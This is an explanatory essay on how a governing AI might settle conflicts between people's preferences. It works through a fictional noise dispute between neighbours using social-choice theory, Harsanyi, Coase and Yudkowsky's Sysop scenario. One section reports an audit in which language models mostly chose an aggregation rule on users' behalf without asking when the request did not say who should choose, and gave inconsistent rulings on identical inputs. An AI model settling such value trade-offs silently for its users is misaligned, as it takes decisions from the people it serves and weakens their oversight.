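# How a governing AI system would resolve conflicts between individuals' preferences

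## What does it mean for an AI system to settle a dispute between two people?

A governing AI is one or more AI systems with authority to make or enforce decisions that bind the people of a community. No such system runs a whole society today. Much of what governments do is decide between people who want incompatible things, and an AI that ran a society would take over that work. It would need a principle for making each decision and a mechanism for carrying it out. Economists, lawyers and philosophers worked on both long before anyone considered giving the job to an AI.

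Ana and Ben are fictional neighbours who share a wall. Ana drums at home in the evening, when Ben needs to sleep because he starts work before dawn. Ana can keep drumming (Play), she can stop (Quiet), or someone can pay for panels that muffle most of the sound (Soundproof). The table shows how much each outcome is worth to each neighbour, in money per month. These numbers are also fictional, and they stay the same from here on so that we can compare rival principles on the same facts.

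| Outcome | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Cost someone must bear | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Quiet | 0 | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Soundproof | 90 | 140 | 60 | 170 |

With the panels, neither neighbour gets quite the outcome they like best. Ana loses 10 because the room sounds duller, and Ben loses 20 because some noise still gets through. Together they would have 230, or 170 after the bill.

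### Why better information does not end the conflict

Suppose Ben complains that Ana played until midnight on Tuesday, and Ana says she stopped at nine. They disagree about a fact, and a recording from the hallway would settle the dispute. Or suppose the building's leases rule out "loud instruments" after eight, and they disagree about whether a rubber practice pad counts. Someone then has to read the clause, look at how other people have read it, and rule. Both questions have better and worse answers, and more evidence or closer reading helps to find the better one.

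Ana and Ben could agree about the hours, the decibels, Ben's alarm clock and even each other's figures in the table, and Ana would still want to drum while Ben wanted to sleep. Neither of them is making a mistake that an AI system could correct. Even if the system had perfect information about the building, including exactly how much each neighbour stands to lose, it could not determine from that information alone which of them should lose.

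Information still does some good. It might reveal panels that neither neighbour had heard of, or show that Ben's early shifts end in March. It can also resolve a quarrel that rests on a false belief, for example if Ben thinks Ana plays to spite him. But even if the panels are available, someone has to pay 60 a month for them, and each neighbour would rather the other paid.

Most AI tools that now help with disputes work on facts and contracts. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, for example, handles two-party construction cases that are decided on documents alone. The law firm Dechert, writing on the legal site Mondaq in May 2026, says such tools can handle straightforward, contract-driven disputes but not complex or subjective ones. Contract disputes are easier because the parties agreed who would give way when they signed. A governing AI would often have no such agreement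 to read, so it would have to decide the terms itself.

### Preferences, utilities and Pareto improvements

A preference is a person's ranking of possible outcomes, whatever the reason for it. Ana ranks Play above Soundproof and Soundproof above Quiet, and Ben ranks them in the reverse order. Both rankings hold no matter who pays for the panels. If Ana paid the full 60, she would still have 30 under Soundproof, compared with 0 under Quiet. If Ben paid it, he would have 80 under Soundproof, compared with 0 under Play.

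A utility is a number for how strongly a person prefers an outcome. It carries more information than a ranking but requires more assumptions. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, a paper on whose goals AI systems should serve, point out that every utility function yields a ranking but that some rankings fit no utility function. Their example is lexicographic preferences, in which one good takes absolute priority over another. If Ben would not give up a minute of sleep for any sum of money, nobody could write 160 in his column. They add that real people weigh several goals at once and shift the weights over time, so their behaviour may match no utility function. The table ignores these difficulties to make the arithmetic possible, so Ana and Ben are simpler than real neighbours.

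The noise Ben hears from Ana's drumming is an externality, an effect of one person's action on another who did not agree to it. Korinek and Balwit's definition also requires that the person who benefits pays no compensation. So if Ana paid Ben enough for him to accept the noise, the externality would be gone even though the drums would be just as loud. She will not, because he would want at least 160 for evenings that are worth 100 to her. Korinek and Balwit also warn against trying to eliminate every externality. In the table, Quiet removes all the noise but yields 160 in total, less than the 170 from Soundproof, which lets some noise through.

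A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Such changes are the easiest for any authority to defend. If the outcome changes from Play to Quiet, Ben gains 160 but Ana loses 100, and changing back reverses the gain and the loss, so neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other. This would be true even if quiet were worth 160,000 to Ben, because any loss disqualifies a change, however much someone else gains.

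Soundproof by itself does no better. It gives Ana 90 where Play gave her 100, and Ben 140 where Quiet gave him 160, even before anyone pays for the panels. Payments can fix this. If they start from Play, and Ben pays the 60 for the panels and gives Ana another 10, she is back at 100 and he has 70 instead of 0, which is a Pareto improvement on Play. But Ben might well ask why Play was the starting point, and why he should pay 70 a month to sleep in his own bed.

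### Four roles for an AI system

What an AI system does with these numbers depends on the job it has.

The AI system could be a central authority that hears both neighbours and issues a binding decision. For this it would need both columns of the table and an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one decision. If its rule were to pick the highest joint value, it would order Soundproof and then have to decide who pays. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) models any deployed AI system as an aggregation rule and observes that when developers make choices that people disagree about, they usually weigh those people's preferences implicitly or not at all. An authority with no stated rule would therefore still favour Ana or Ben because of the data and objectives its developers used to train it, even though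 the developers knew nothing about either neighbour.

Bachmann and colleagues would open the development process to collective input, beginning with whether to use an AI system for the purpose at all. Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, similarly argues in *AI and Civil Justice* (2026) that whether people or machines should do judges' work is a "democratic question" that the public and the taxpayer should answer, not judges.

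An enforcer of fixed rights has a narrower job and needs neither column. It checks whether Ana may make noise at that hour and stops whoever oversteps. The best-known example is the Sysop scenario, Eliezer Yudkowsky's early idea of a superintelligence that works like an operating system for the physical world and blocks violations of people's rights. In the drumming case, an enforcer produces Play or Quiet, depending on the rule, and Soundproof happens only if the neighbours arrange it themselves. Korinek and Balwit describe rights as a common way for a society to fix the points on which it agrees while leaving people free on the rest. This approach is attractive because an enforcer needs to know very little about anyone's wishes, but someone else must already have decided whether drumming is allowed in the evening.

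A mediator proposes terms that neither side has to accept. Suppose it suggests Soundproof with the bill split evenly, which leaves Ana with 60 and Ben with 110. If the neighbours know whether Ana may lawfully drum, one of them will refuse. If she may, she has 100 without a deal, and if she may not, Ben has 160 without one. They could both accept the even split only if they were unsure of the rule or felt some goodwill. A mediator that ignores what each person would have without a deal will keep proposing terms that sound fair but that one side has good reason to reject.

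The last job is that of a personal agent, an AI system that negotiates or decides on behalf of one person, its principal, and is not responsible for the other side's interests. Ana's agent might open by asking Ben to pay for the panels plus an extra sum, and Ben's might reply that the noise is Ana's, so she should pay. Much of the outcome then depends on how each side makes concessions. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues) compared the timing and rigidity of concessions by four language models with those of human negotiators. A personal agent needs its own principal's figures and does better the more accurately it guesses the other side's.

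Of the four roles, only the authority and the enforcer bind anyone, so only they are governing AI in the strict sense. A working system would probably combine several roles. Personal agents might bargain first, with a mediator stepping in if they stalled and an authority deciding whatever was left. The roles can also be hard to tell apart. Briggs wonders whether a litigant is really getting a human judge if the judge only approves the AI's plan of action and reviews its draft. A mediator whose proposals everybody accepts out of habit raises a similar question, because it decides disputes in practice without any formal power to bind people.

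### Serving one user and serving everyone affected

The roles also differ in whose goals the AI system is supposed to pursue. Korinek and Balwit define direct alignment as pursuing goals consistent with those of the system's operator, regardless of the effects on others. They define social alignment as pursuing goals consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. Ana's personal agent should be directly aligned with her, but a central authority that served her regardless of the effects on others would be corrupt.

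Suppose Ana asks a home assistant to find her the best hour for practice. It checks her calendar and how well she has played at different times, then books half past nine every night. This is a complete success as direct alignment, because the system understood and carried out Ana's request, but her practice keeps Ben awake. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar problem on a larger scale. A developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system achieves its assigned goal but harms other people.

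In the second version of their story, the developer is dismayed by the polarisation. The software and its effects are the same, but direct alignment has now failed as well, because the goal he gave the system was narrower than what he wanted. Similarly, if Ana would hate to keep Ben awake, her assistant has failed her too, and a better understanding of her wishes would protect him. If she does not care, understanding her better will not help Ben. Protecting him then requires something beyond Ana and her assistant, such as a law, a social norm or another agent acting for him.

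Korinek and Balwit say that a perfectly altruistic operator, who gives Ben's welfare the same weight as anyone's, would in principle close the gap. But they warn that the altruist becomes a dictator once people change their minds or the altruist's idea of what they want departs from what they do want. Without a democratic process, there may be nothing to correct the error. A governing AI built to care equally about everyone would carry the same risk.

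The definition of social alignment itself raises a harder difficulty. With direct alignment, the principal is one person or organisation, who has to work out a goal and convey it to the system, which then has to act on it. With social alignment, the principal is society at large, which may have no settled goal on the point. Korinek and Balwit accept this and don't require a full ranking of outcomes. Society will usually agree on part of the ranking, and a system counts as socially aligned if it never goes against that part. The residents of Ana and Ben's building might all agree that Soundproof beats both Play and Quiet, but be unable to agree on whether Play beats Quiet. While panels are available, the shared part of the ranking settles the choice. If the wall turns out to be unsuitable for panels, it doesn't, and by their account whatever the system chooses is likely to be contentious.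 The definition also leaves open how much Ben counts against Ana.

As of late 2026, AI systems draft decisions and propose terms, but people usually make the final decision. The American Arbitration Association's software drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. In a Los Angeles pilot, judges must review and edit what the software writes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). Abu Dhabi's new judicial platform recommends decisions in some criminal cases, but officials need not follow them, according to WAM's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launches first phase of Judicial AI Platform* (2026). In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) concludes from the current federal statute that US courts cannot enforce an arbitration award that an AI system made without human involvement.

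## Can the system add up what everyone wants?

A central authority that has to choose between Play and Quiet needs an aggregation rule. The obvious one is to add up what each outcome is worth to everybody and choose the outcome with the highest total. Utilitarian philosophers have wanted something like this since Jeremy Bentham made the doctrine famous in 1789, but they were slow to explain why an authority should add the numbers rather than, say, consider only whoever ends up worst off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all took the adding for granted. The economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

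### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument starts from gambles, which can measure how strongly Ana feels about the panels. Suppose she would trade them for a gamble between Play and Quiet only if the chance of Play were at least 90%. Then on a scale where Quiet is 0 and Play is 1, the panels are worth 0.9 to her. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions has a scale like this and always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. One of the conditions, independence, will matter later. It requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when the same chance of some third outcome is mixed into both.

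Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises. Each person's ranking of gambles meets the consistency conditions. The overall ranking, from better to worse for the whole community, meets them too. And if a gamble is at least as good as another for every person, it ranks at least as high overall, and strictly higher if it is strictly better for somebody. Economists call this last premise ex ante Pareto, because it applies the Pareto idea before anyone knows how the gamble turns out. The theorem is that any overall ranking that meets all three premises is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. (In 1955 Harsanyi assumed only that society is indifferent when everybody is, which allows a weight to be zero or even negative. The stronger premise makes every weight positive.)

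A small case shows why the answer has to be a sum. On a good evening, both neighbours get what they want, because Ana drums while Ben is asleep at his sister's. On a bad evening, neither does, because a burst pipe stops the drumming and keeps Ben awake. We set the social value of the good evening at 1 and that of the bad evening at 0. Play, where only Ana is happy, has social value *a*, and Quiet, where only Ben is happy, has social value *b*.

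Now toss a coin between the good evening and the bad one, and toss another between Play and Quiet. In both tosses Ana has an even chance of drumming and Ben has an even chance of sleeping, so neither of them cares which toss takes place. By ex ante Pareto the two tosses must have the same social value. The good-or-bad toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, and the Play-or-Quiet toss is worth ½*a* + ½*b*, so *a* + *b* = 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk take the same steps with fruit in place of drums, and by including middling outcomes they reach the general form:

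social value = *a* × Ana's utility + *b* × Ben's utility

Harsanyi showed that an authority that accepts his premises has to act as though it had weights, but he left the authority to find how large *a* and *b* are. They could both be 0.5, or *a* could be 0.9 and *b* 0.1. The authority should order Play if *a* is above 0.5 and Quiet if it is below.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to one of the premises, that the independence condition applies to society. Suppose *a* and *b* are equal, so that Play and Quiet have the same value. The condition then requires a coin toss between them to have that value too. Many people would say the toss is better than ordering Play, because it gives Ben a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that having had a fair chance is worth something to Ben and belongs in his column. The theorem then still holds, but an authority can no longer fill in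 the table without knowing how it will decide.

### Whose unit is bigger?

If the wall could not hold the panels, the choice would be between Play and Quiet. Measured in money, Quiet wins by 160 to 100. If the authority instead rescales each person's preferences so that their worse option counts as 0 and their better one as 1, Play scores 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, Quiet scores the reverse, and the two options tie. Both procedures are weighted sums of the kind Harsanyi's theorem allows. Under such a sum, Play wins exactly when a unit of money matters more than 1.6 times as much to Ana as to Ben.

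Money is a useful measure because people already use it to compare unlike things, and an outsider can observe what they pay. But a rich person will pay more than a poor person for the same relief. If Ben earned so much that a unit of money mattered half as much to him as to Ana, his 160 would equal 80 of hers, and Play would win.

The 0-to-1 scale gives each neighbour the same total influence, so nobody gets a larger say by being rich or by feeling strongly. Equal influence is also a flaw, because the options would still tie if quiet were worth 160,000 to Ben. The scores depend on which options are listed, too. If the list included a brass band that rehearses all night, worth 0 to Ana and −160 to Ben, Ben's scale would run from −160 to 160, with Play at 0.5 and Quiet at 1. Play would then beat Quiet by 1.5 to 1, even though neither neighbour wants the band.

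Harsanyi's encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) gives the example of asking which of your friends would most enjoy a concert ticket you cannot use. To answer, you compare utility differences, or how much each friend would gain. Adding utilities requires only this kind of comparison. A rule that favours the worst-off person, like the one John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice*, requires comparing utility levels to determine whose life is going worse. An authority might be able to tell that Ben gains more from Quiet than Ana gains from Play without knowing which of them has the better life.

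Harsanyi thought such comparisons were possible because people's tastes have causes. Upbringing, genes and experience explain why Ana likes drumming, so in principle a single function, the same for everyone, could take a person's situation and those causes and return a utility. Nobody knows this function, so we use rough estimates, and we should expect to get people from other cultures wrong. These judgements can still be meaningful when they are mistaken, and Harsanyi thought economists had exaggerated the difficulty of making them about ordinary pleasures and troubles. He was less confident about culture. If admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art claim to love it and you feel nothing, you may have no way to tell whether they do. By that standard, Ben's lost sleep is easy to judge, but Ana's enjoyment of drumming may be hard. A governing AI with years of data on both neighbours would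 presumably estimate better than a judge could, but no one could check its estimates directly or tell a wrong one from a right one.

The authority can't work out how to compare Ana's well-being with Ben's from impartiality alone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if two outcomes are equally good whenever they differ only in who has which level of well-being, then Ana and Ben must share one utility scale and have equal weights. But the authority must know which levels match before it can apply this principle. Harsanyi's thought experiment, in which an observer has an equal chance of being either neighbour, has the same problem, because the observer must already be able to compare being Ana at her drums with being Ben asleep.

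Researchers can measure well-being in several ways, but each relies on an assumption. They can count the smallest changes in pleasure a person can notice, but this counts a more sensitive person as gaining more from the same improvement. They can measure hormones or how neurons fire, but the same reading may correspond to different levels of well-being in different circumstances. Health economists ask how many people in one health state it would take to balance one person in another, but this method already adds well-being across people, which is the step that needs justifying.

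Even a shared scale leaves open how well-being should be distributed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare two people with 5 units of well-being each to a pair with 10 and 0. The pairs are equal if we sum well-being. If we instead sum utility, and utility is the square root of well-being, the even pair wins by about 4.5 to 3.2, because a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Amartya Sen used this difference to object to Harsanyi's argument, which had shown that social value is a sum of utilities but not that those utilities measure well-being. Greaves answers that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi had not confused it with anything. She may be right about the word, but an authority would still have to decide how much to favour people who have less.

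Bachmann and colleagues propose that where groups affected by an AI system might deserve different weights, the public should set those weights democratically, for example through a deliberative council advised by experts. I think this is the only kind of answer available, but the council's members will also disagree, and they will need a rule for combining their views.

### Rankings without intensities

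An authority could stop trying to measure how strongly people want things and ask them only to rank the options. Suppose it uses a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent social ranking. Suppose also that the rule puts X above Y whenever everybody does, and that its order for X and Y depends only on how people rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any such rule has a dictator, one person whose strict preferences always prevail.

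Popular voting rules avoid dictatorship by breaking the condition about X and Y. In a Borda count, each person gives 0 points to their last choice, 1 to the next, and so on up. With Play, Soundproof and Quiet on the list, Ana gives 2, 1 and 0 points, Ben gives 0, 1 and 2, and all three options tie. Suppose the list gains a fourth option, Quiet with a notice about it in the hallway, which both neighbours like slightly less than plain Quiet. Ana now gives 3 points to Play, 2 to Soundproof and 1 to Quiet. Ben gives 3 to Quiet, 2 to Quiet with the notice and 1 to Soundproof. Quiet wins with 4 points, although neither neighbour ranks the original three differently.

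Developers already use a rule much like this one to train language models. The training relies partly on people picking the better of two responses, and a scoring model learns from those picks. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring model, the standard method ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. It therefore tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. It also has the same weakness with near-duplicates, which matters because a language model can produce any number of paraphrases of the same answer.

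Another approach lets groups block options. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that give a minority blocking power in proportion to its size. Under one of them, a group can block an option if none of its members approves of it and they all prefer a large enough share of the listed options to it. For one neighbour out of two, "large enough" means more than half of the list. Ana prefers two of the three options to Quiet, so she can block Quiet if she does not approve of it, and Ben can block Play in the same way. Neither can block Soundproof, so if both use their blocks, only Soundproof remains, and no one has had to compare the neighbours' utilities. If the panels were not available, the rule would not settle the conflict, because each neighbour would prefer only half of the list to their worse option and so could not block it.

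### Which wishes should count?

Suppose only 90 of Ben's 160 comes from lost sleep, and the other 70 comes from disapproval of drummers. He thinks drumming is vulgar and would want Ana to stop even if he lived across town. His disapproval is a meddlesome preference, a wish about how someone else lives that doesn't depend on any effect on the person who holds it. Quiet wins by 160 to 100 if the authority counts this preference, but Play wins by 100 to 90 if the authority leaves it out.

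Some wishes are worse than Ben's. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, observes that if utilities are all that matters, a starving person's gain from a meal looks the same as his gain from indulging his sadism. In a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that we count other people's wishes out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. It is less clear that this argument excludes Ben's 70, since he may wish Ana well and sincerely believe that she would be happier with a cello.

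A distinction drawn by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin does cover it. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin separated personal preferences, about what a person has or does, from external preferences, about what others should have or do. He argued that counting external preferences lets some people's chances depend on how much others respect them or their way of life. Suppose two top-floor residents cannot hear the drums but share Ben's opinion of drummers, and their preferences count for 30 each. Adding their 60 to Ben's 90 for lost sleep would make Ana lose 150 to 100, when she would otherwise win 100 to 90. Dworkin would also exclude favorable external preferences, so Ana could not win by having admirers.

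The economist Ng reaches a similar conclusion by starting from welfare, and would leave people's concern for others' welfare out of social evaluation, whether that concern is kind or malicious. This reasoning applies to wishes that do not affect the holder's own happiness. If thinking about Ana playing her drums makes Ben miserable, his misery is a loss of welfare like any other, and some of the 70 may have to be added back.

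*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for safe AI, which begins with a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them ultimately from human behaviour. Taken literally, its objective includes nasty preferences. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes a person's utility as their own well-being plus some multiple of other people's, positive for someone kind and negative for someone malicious. If Ben resented Ana herself, a multiple of −0.7 applied to the 100 she gets from drumming would produce exactly his 70. Like Harsanyi, Russell would have the machine give malice no weight. He is more hesitant about envy and pride. They have the same mathematical form, since an envious person also gains when others have less, but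 they are so common in ordinary life that a machine that ignored them would ignore much of what people want.

The most serious objection to all these filters is that they require the system to judge motives. Ben would make the same complaint, and pay the same sum to stop the noise, whether he was tired or disapproved of drumming. In laboratory games, some people destroy other players' money for no gain, some because they seem to enjoy it and others because they expect the other player to strike first. The system could compare the 160 Ben would pay to stop the drumming with what he would pay to be rid of an equally loud dehumidifier. If that were 90, the remaining 70 would look like disapproval. But people sleep worse through noise they resent. If Ben's contempt for drummers keeps him awake, the lost sleep is real, and no measurement will divide it into a part that counts and a part that doesn't.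 He would also have a strong incentive to attribute all 160 to tiredness.

The power to filter is worrying because an authority that may discount wishes it finds hostile could use that power to discount its critics. But refusing to filter favours Ana's neighbours, whose opinions could then determine how she spends her evenings. One solution is to give Ana a set of personal choices in which other people's wishes don't count, though Sen's liberal paradox shows that such protection can conflict with the Pareto principle.

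### When people also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's premises concern choices between gambles, and people often disagree about the odds. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2018 conference paper by Desai, Critch and Russell, works out what an efficient policy looks like for an AI system whose principals hold different beliefs. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

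If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement in advance. No fixed pair of weights can produce it. Critch and Russell (2017) checked every case in *Servant of Many Masters* and found that with roughly equal weights the robot always splits the cake, and with lopsided weights it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. An efficient policy has to change the weights as evidence comes in. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned in advance to what the robot has since observed, so whoever predicted better gains influence. If the two share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum, as in Harsanyi.

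Desai and colleagues also tried the idea in a simulated grid world. One principal believed every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed ice would make a fifth of moves fail and wanted goal 2. In a world without slips, the agent headed towards goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. In the slippery world, a single slip cut the first principal's weight to zero. The losing side's expectations dropped sharply in both worlds, and the researchers worry that a loser might then want to leave the arrangement.

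In the neighbours' case, suppose Ana is 80% sure that it will rain on the first of the month, and Ben is 80% sure that it won't. They could agree on Play for the month if it rains that day and Quiet if it stays dry. Ana would then expect 80 and Ben 128, compared with 50 and 80 from a coin toss. But if the true chance of rain is 50%, the deal has the same expected value for each of them as the coin toss, so the improvement exists only in their forecasts.

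The weights also compound over time, so if both keep making the same forecasts and it rains three times in a row, Ana's weight grows to 64 times Ben's, and she can drum the next month whatever the weather. Ben might have no complaint if they had both knowingly agreed to this. But citizens seldom make such an agreement with their government, and it is hard to see why being good at forecasting should give anyone more say over the noise in a building. Greaves reports an objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes, but their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. A governing AI that follows their advice would use the best available forecast for everyone and keep the weights fixed. Ana and Ben would then sometimes get a policy that both of them, judging by their own forecasts, think is worse than another available policy.

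### Who picks the rule?

Current language models already combine people's preferences when asked, and they usually pick the rule themselves. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) audited GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each task gave a model two users' ratings of five options and asked for one joint recommendation. Du compared the answers with two established rules. The sum rule picks the option with the highest combined rating, and the least-misery rule picks the option whose lower rating of the two is highest. In one case, the users rated option C at 1 and 9 and option D at 4 and 4, so the sum rule picks C and the least-misery rule picks D.

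Du built 1,000 pairs of users with random ratings and another 1,000 from real film ratings. In each set, the two rules picked different options for 600 pairs. They picked the same option for 200 pairs whose users had different favourites, and in the remaining 200 pairs both users had the same favourite. Du gave every model each pair under three instructions. The first asked for a recommendation. The second told the model not to decide how to trade off the users' preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The third authorised the model to choose an approach and explain it. An automated judge coded the resulting 18,000 responses. People checked 270 of them and agreed with the judge's main codes at least 98.5% of the time.

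When the rules conflicted and the request didn't say who should choose between them, GPT made a recommendation without asking in 93.3% of cases, Qwen in 96.1% and Claude in 97.9%. When users kept the choice for themselves, GPT decided once in 1,200 cases, and Qwen and Claude never did. The models nearly always explained what each approach would lead to and asked which one the user wanted. Under the same instruction, when both users had the same favourite, the models still recommended it in 82.8% to 100% of cases, so general caution doesn't fully explain why they left the choice to users when the rules conflicted. When users handed over the choice, all three models decided every time.

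However, they decided differently. The table shows the share of recommendations in the conflict cases that matched the sum rule. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the least misery rule.

| Model | Random ratings, nobody assigned the choice | Random ratings, model told to choose | Film ratings, nobody assigned the choice | Film ratings, model told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
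| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

GPT's choices matched the sum rule almost always on random ratings but only a little over half the time on film ratings. With explicit permission to choose, Claude and Qwen matched the rule more often in both settings, while GPT matched it less often on random ratings. Du cautions that a match does not prove that a model was applying the rule. However, all three models made the right choice in all 1,500 trials that told them which rule to use, so inability does not explain the differences.

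The audit covers only two users, five options and a single exchange. It also treats one person's 7 as equal to another's, which assumes away the problem of comparing Ana's preferences with Ben's. Real disputes would give a model more room to vary, but the models were inconsistent even in this simple setting. When Du gave each of them 250 of the conflict cases twice, word for word, without saying who should choose the rule, GPT changed its recommendation in 8.0% of cases, Qwen in 10.0% and Claude in 20.4%. Presenting the same ratings as a choice of restaurant raised the figures to 15.2% for GPT and 17.6% for Qwen, and left Claude's about the same, at 20.0%. Two pairs of neighbours with identical ratings could therefore get different rulings from the same model unless someone had fixed the rule beforehand.

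## Who holds the right to begin with?

When neighbours quarrel about noise, the law gives one of them an entitlement, a legal right that holds unless the two negotiate a different arrangement. Courts seldom try to add up the neighbours' utilities. A governing AI could likewise assign a right instead of comparing Ana's pleasure with Ben's sleep, but someone would first have to decide which of them gets it.

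### A system that only enforces rights

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes how rights would work in the Sysop scenario, where a superintelligence offers everyone alive at the start an equal share of the Solar System, which in 2001 meant a six-billionth, or the option of staying on Earth. People can then ask it for anything, and it refuses only requests that break the "citizenship rules", such as to kill someone, use more than one's share or upgrade another person's mind against their will. Yudkowsky expects a single system for everyone, partly so that nobody can set up an enclave and abuse the people inside it.

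Most people would rarely notice such a system. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who hates interference can do anything with the matter he controls, but gets an "illegal operation" error if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but offers it to show that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

Fixed shares can settle some conflicts. If people could copy themselves at will and every copy received a new share, the copying might impoverish humanity within seconds. Yudkowsky would divide physical matter once, track who owns it from then on, and require anyone who creates a new citizen to transfer enough matter and computing power for that citizen to live on. This works because matter can be counted, so the system can tell how much each person owns.

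The laser is an easy case too, because nobody claims a right to burn down other people's houses. Drumming is harder. Ana plays her own drums in her own room, but the sound goes through the wall to Ben, who is in his own bed. A rule that nothing may cross a boundary would stop the drumming and the laser beam, but also conversation, lamplight and cooking smells, while a rule that anything may cross would allow the laser. Any tolerable rule has to permit some noise at some hours, and Ana and Ben disagree about how much and when. The enforcer cannot settle this by monitoring them more closely, because Ana's drumming violates Ben's rights only if he has a right to quiet.

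The system also can't stay neutral by declining to rule. Sound goes through the wall unless someone stops it, so an AI that did nothing would in effect give Ana the right to make noise.

### The confectioner and the doctor

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is reciprocal. Protecting Ben from Ana's noise harms Ana, so an authority has to decide which of them may harm the other, and it should try to avoid the more serious harm. An older way to settle such disputes is to ask who causes the harm and then restrain or tax that person, but Coase thought this was the wrong question.

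One of Coase's examples is *Sturges v Bridgman*, an English case of 1879. A London confectioner used two mortars and pestles in his kitchen, one of which had stood in the same place for more than 60 years. A doctor occupied the premises behind for eight years without any trouble, then built a consulting room at the end of his garden, against the kitchen. The noise there prevented him from listening to his patients' chests, so he sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. The court held that there had been no nuisance until the doctor built his room, so the confectioner had not acquired a right to continue it.

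The confectioner and the doctor caused the harm together, since the mortars would have disturbed nobody if the doctor had built elsewhere. Coase made the same point about *Bryant v Lefever*, in which a man's chimneys began to smoke after his neighbours raised their wall and stacked timber on their roof. A jury awarded him £40. The appeal judges reversed the award, and one of them reasoned that the man had caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires. Coase replied that the wall and the fires caused it together, since removing either would have cleared the smoke. The judges could blame the fires alone only because they had already decided that the neighbours had a right to build. Similarly, Ana is the sole cause of Ben's bad nights only if he already has a right to quiet.

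Coase then pointed out that the doctor, having won, could still sell his right. If the mortars earned the confectioner more than they cost the doctor, the confectioner could pay him to put up with the noise, move or build a thicker wall. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have paid him to stop whenever the noise cost him more than the mortars earned the confectioner. Under either ruling, the mortars would run only if they were worth more than the harm they did.

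Coase used cattle to explain why the ruling makes no difference. Suppose a rancher's third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. His cost is the same either way, so he makes the same choice.

The economist George Stigler later called this result the Coase theorem. In its usual form, it holds that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right. But someone has to hold it. CORE Econ's *Solving the problem*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of DuPont, which made Teflon in West Virginia with a chemical that polluted the local water. For many years, only the company knew anything about the chemical's effects, and nobody had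 established either a right to use it or a right to water without it, so the two sides had nothing to trade. In 2017, DuPont settled more than 3,550 lawsuits for $671 million.

### The same panels under either right

Suppose the law lets Ana play. If she and Ben reach no deal, she gets 100 and he gets 0, and these figures are called their disagreement point. With the panels, they would have 170 in total after paying for them, a gain of 70. Suppose they split this gain equally, leaving aside whether that is fair. Ben pays 60 for the panels and another 45 to Ana. She ends with 90 + 45 = 135, and he ends with 140 − 105 = 35.

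Now suppose Ben has a right to quiet. Without a deal, Ana gets 0 and Ben gets 160, so the panels create a gain of only 10. Ana pays the 60 for the panels and gives Ben 25 for the noise that still gets through. She ends with 90 − 85 = 5, and he ends with 140 + 25 = 165.

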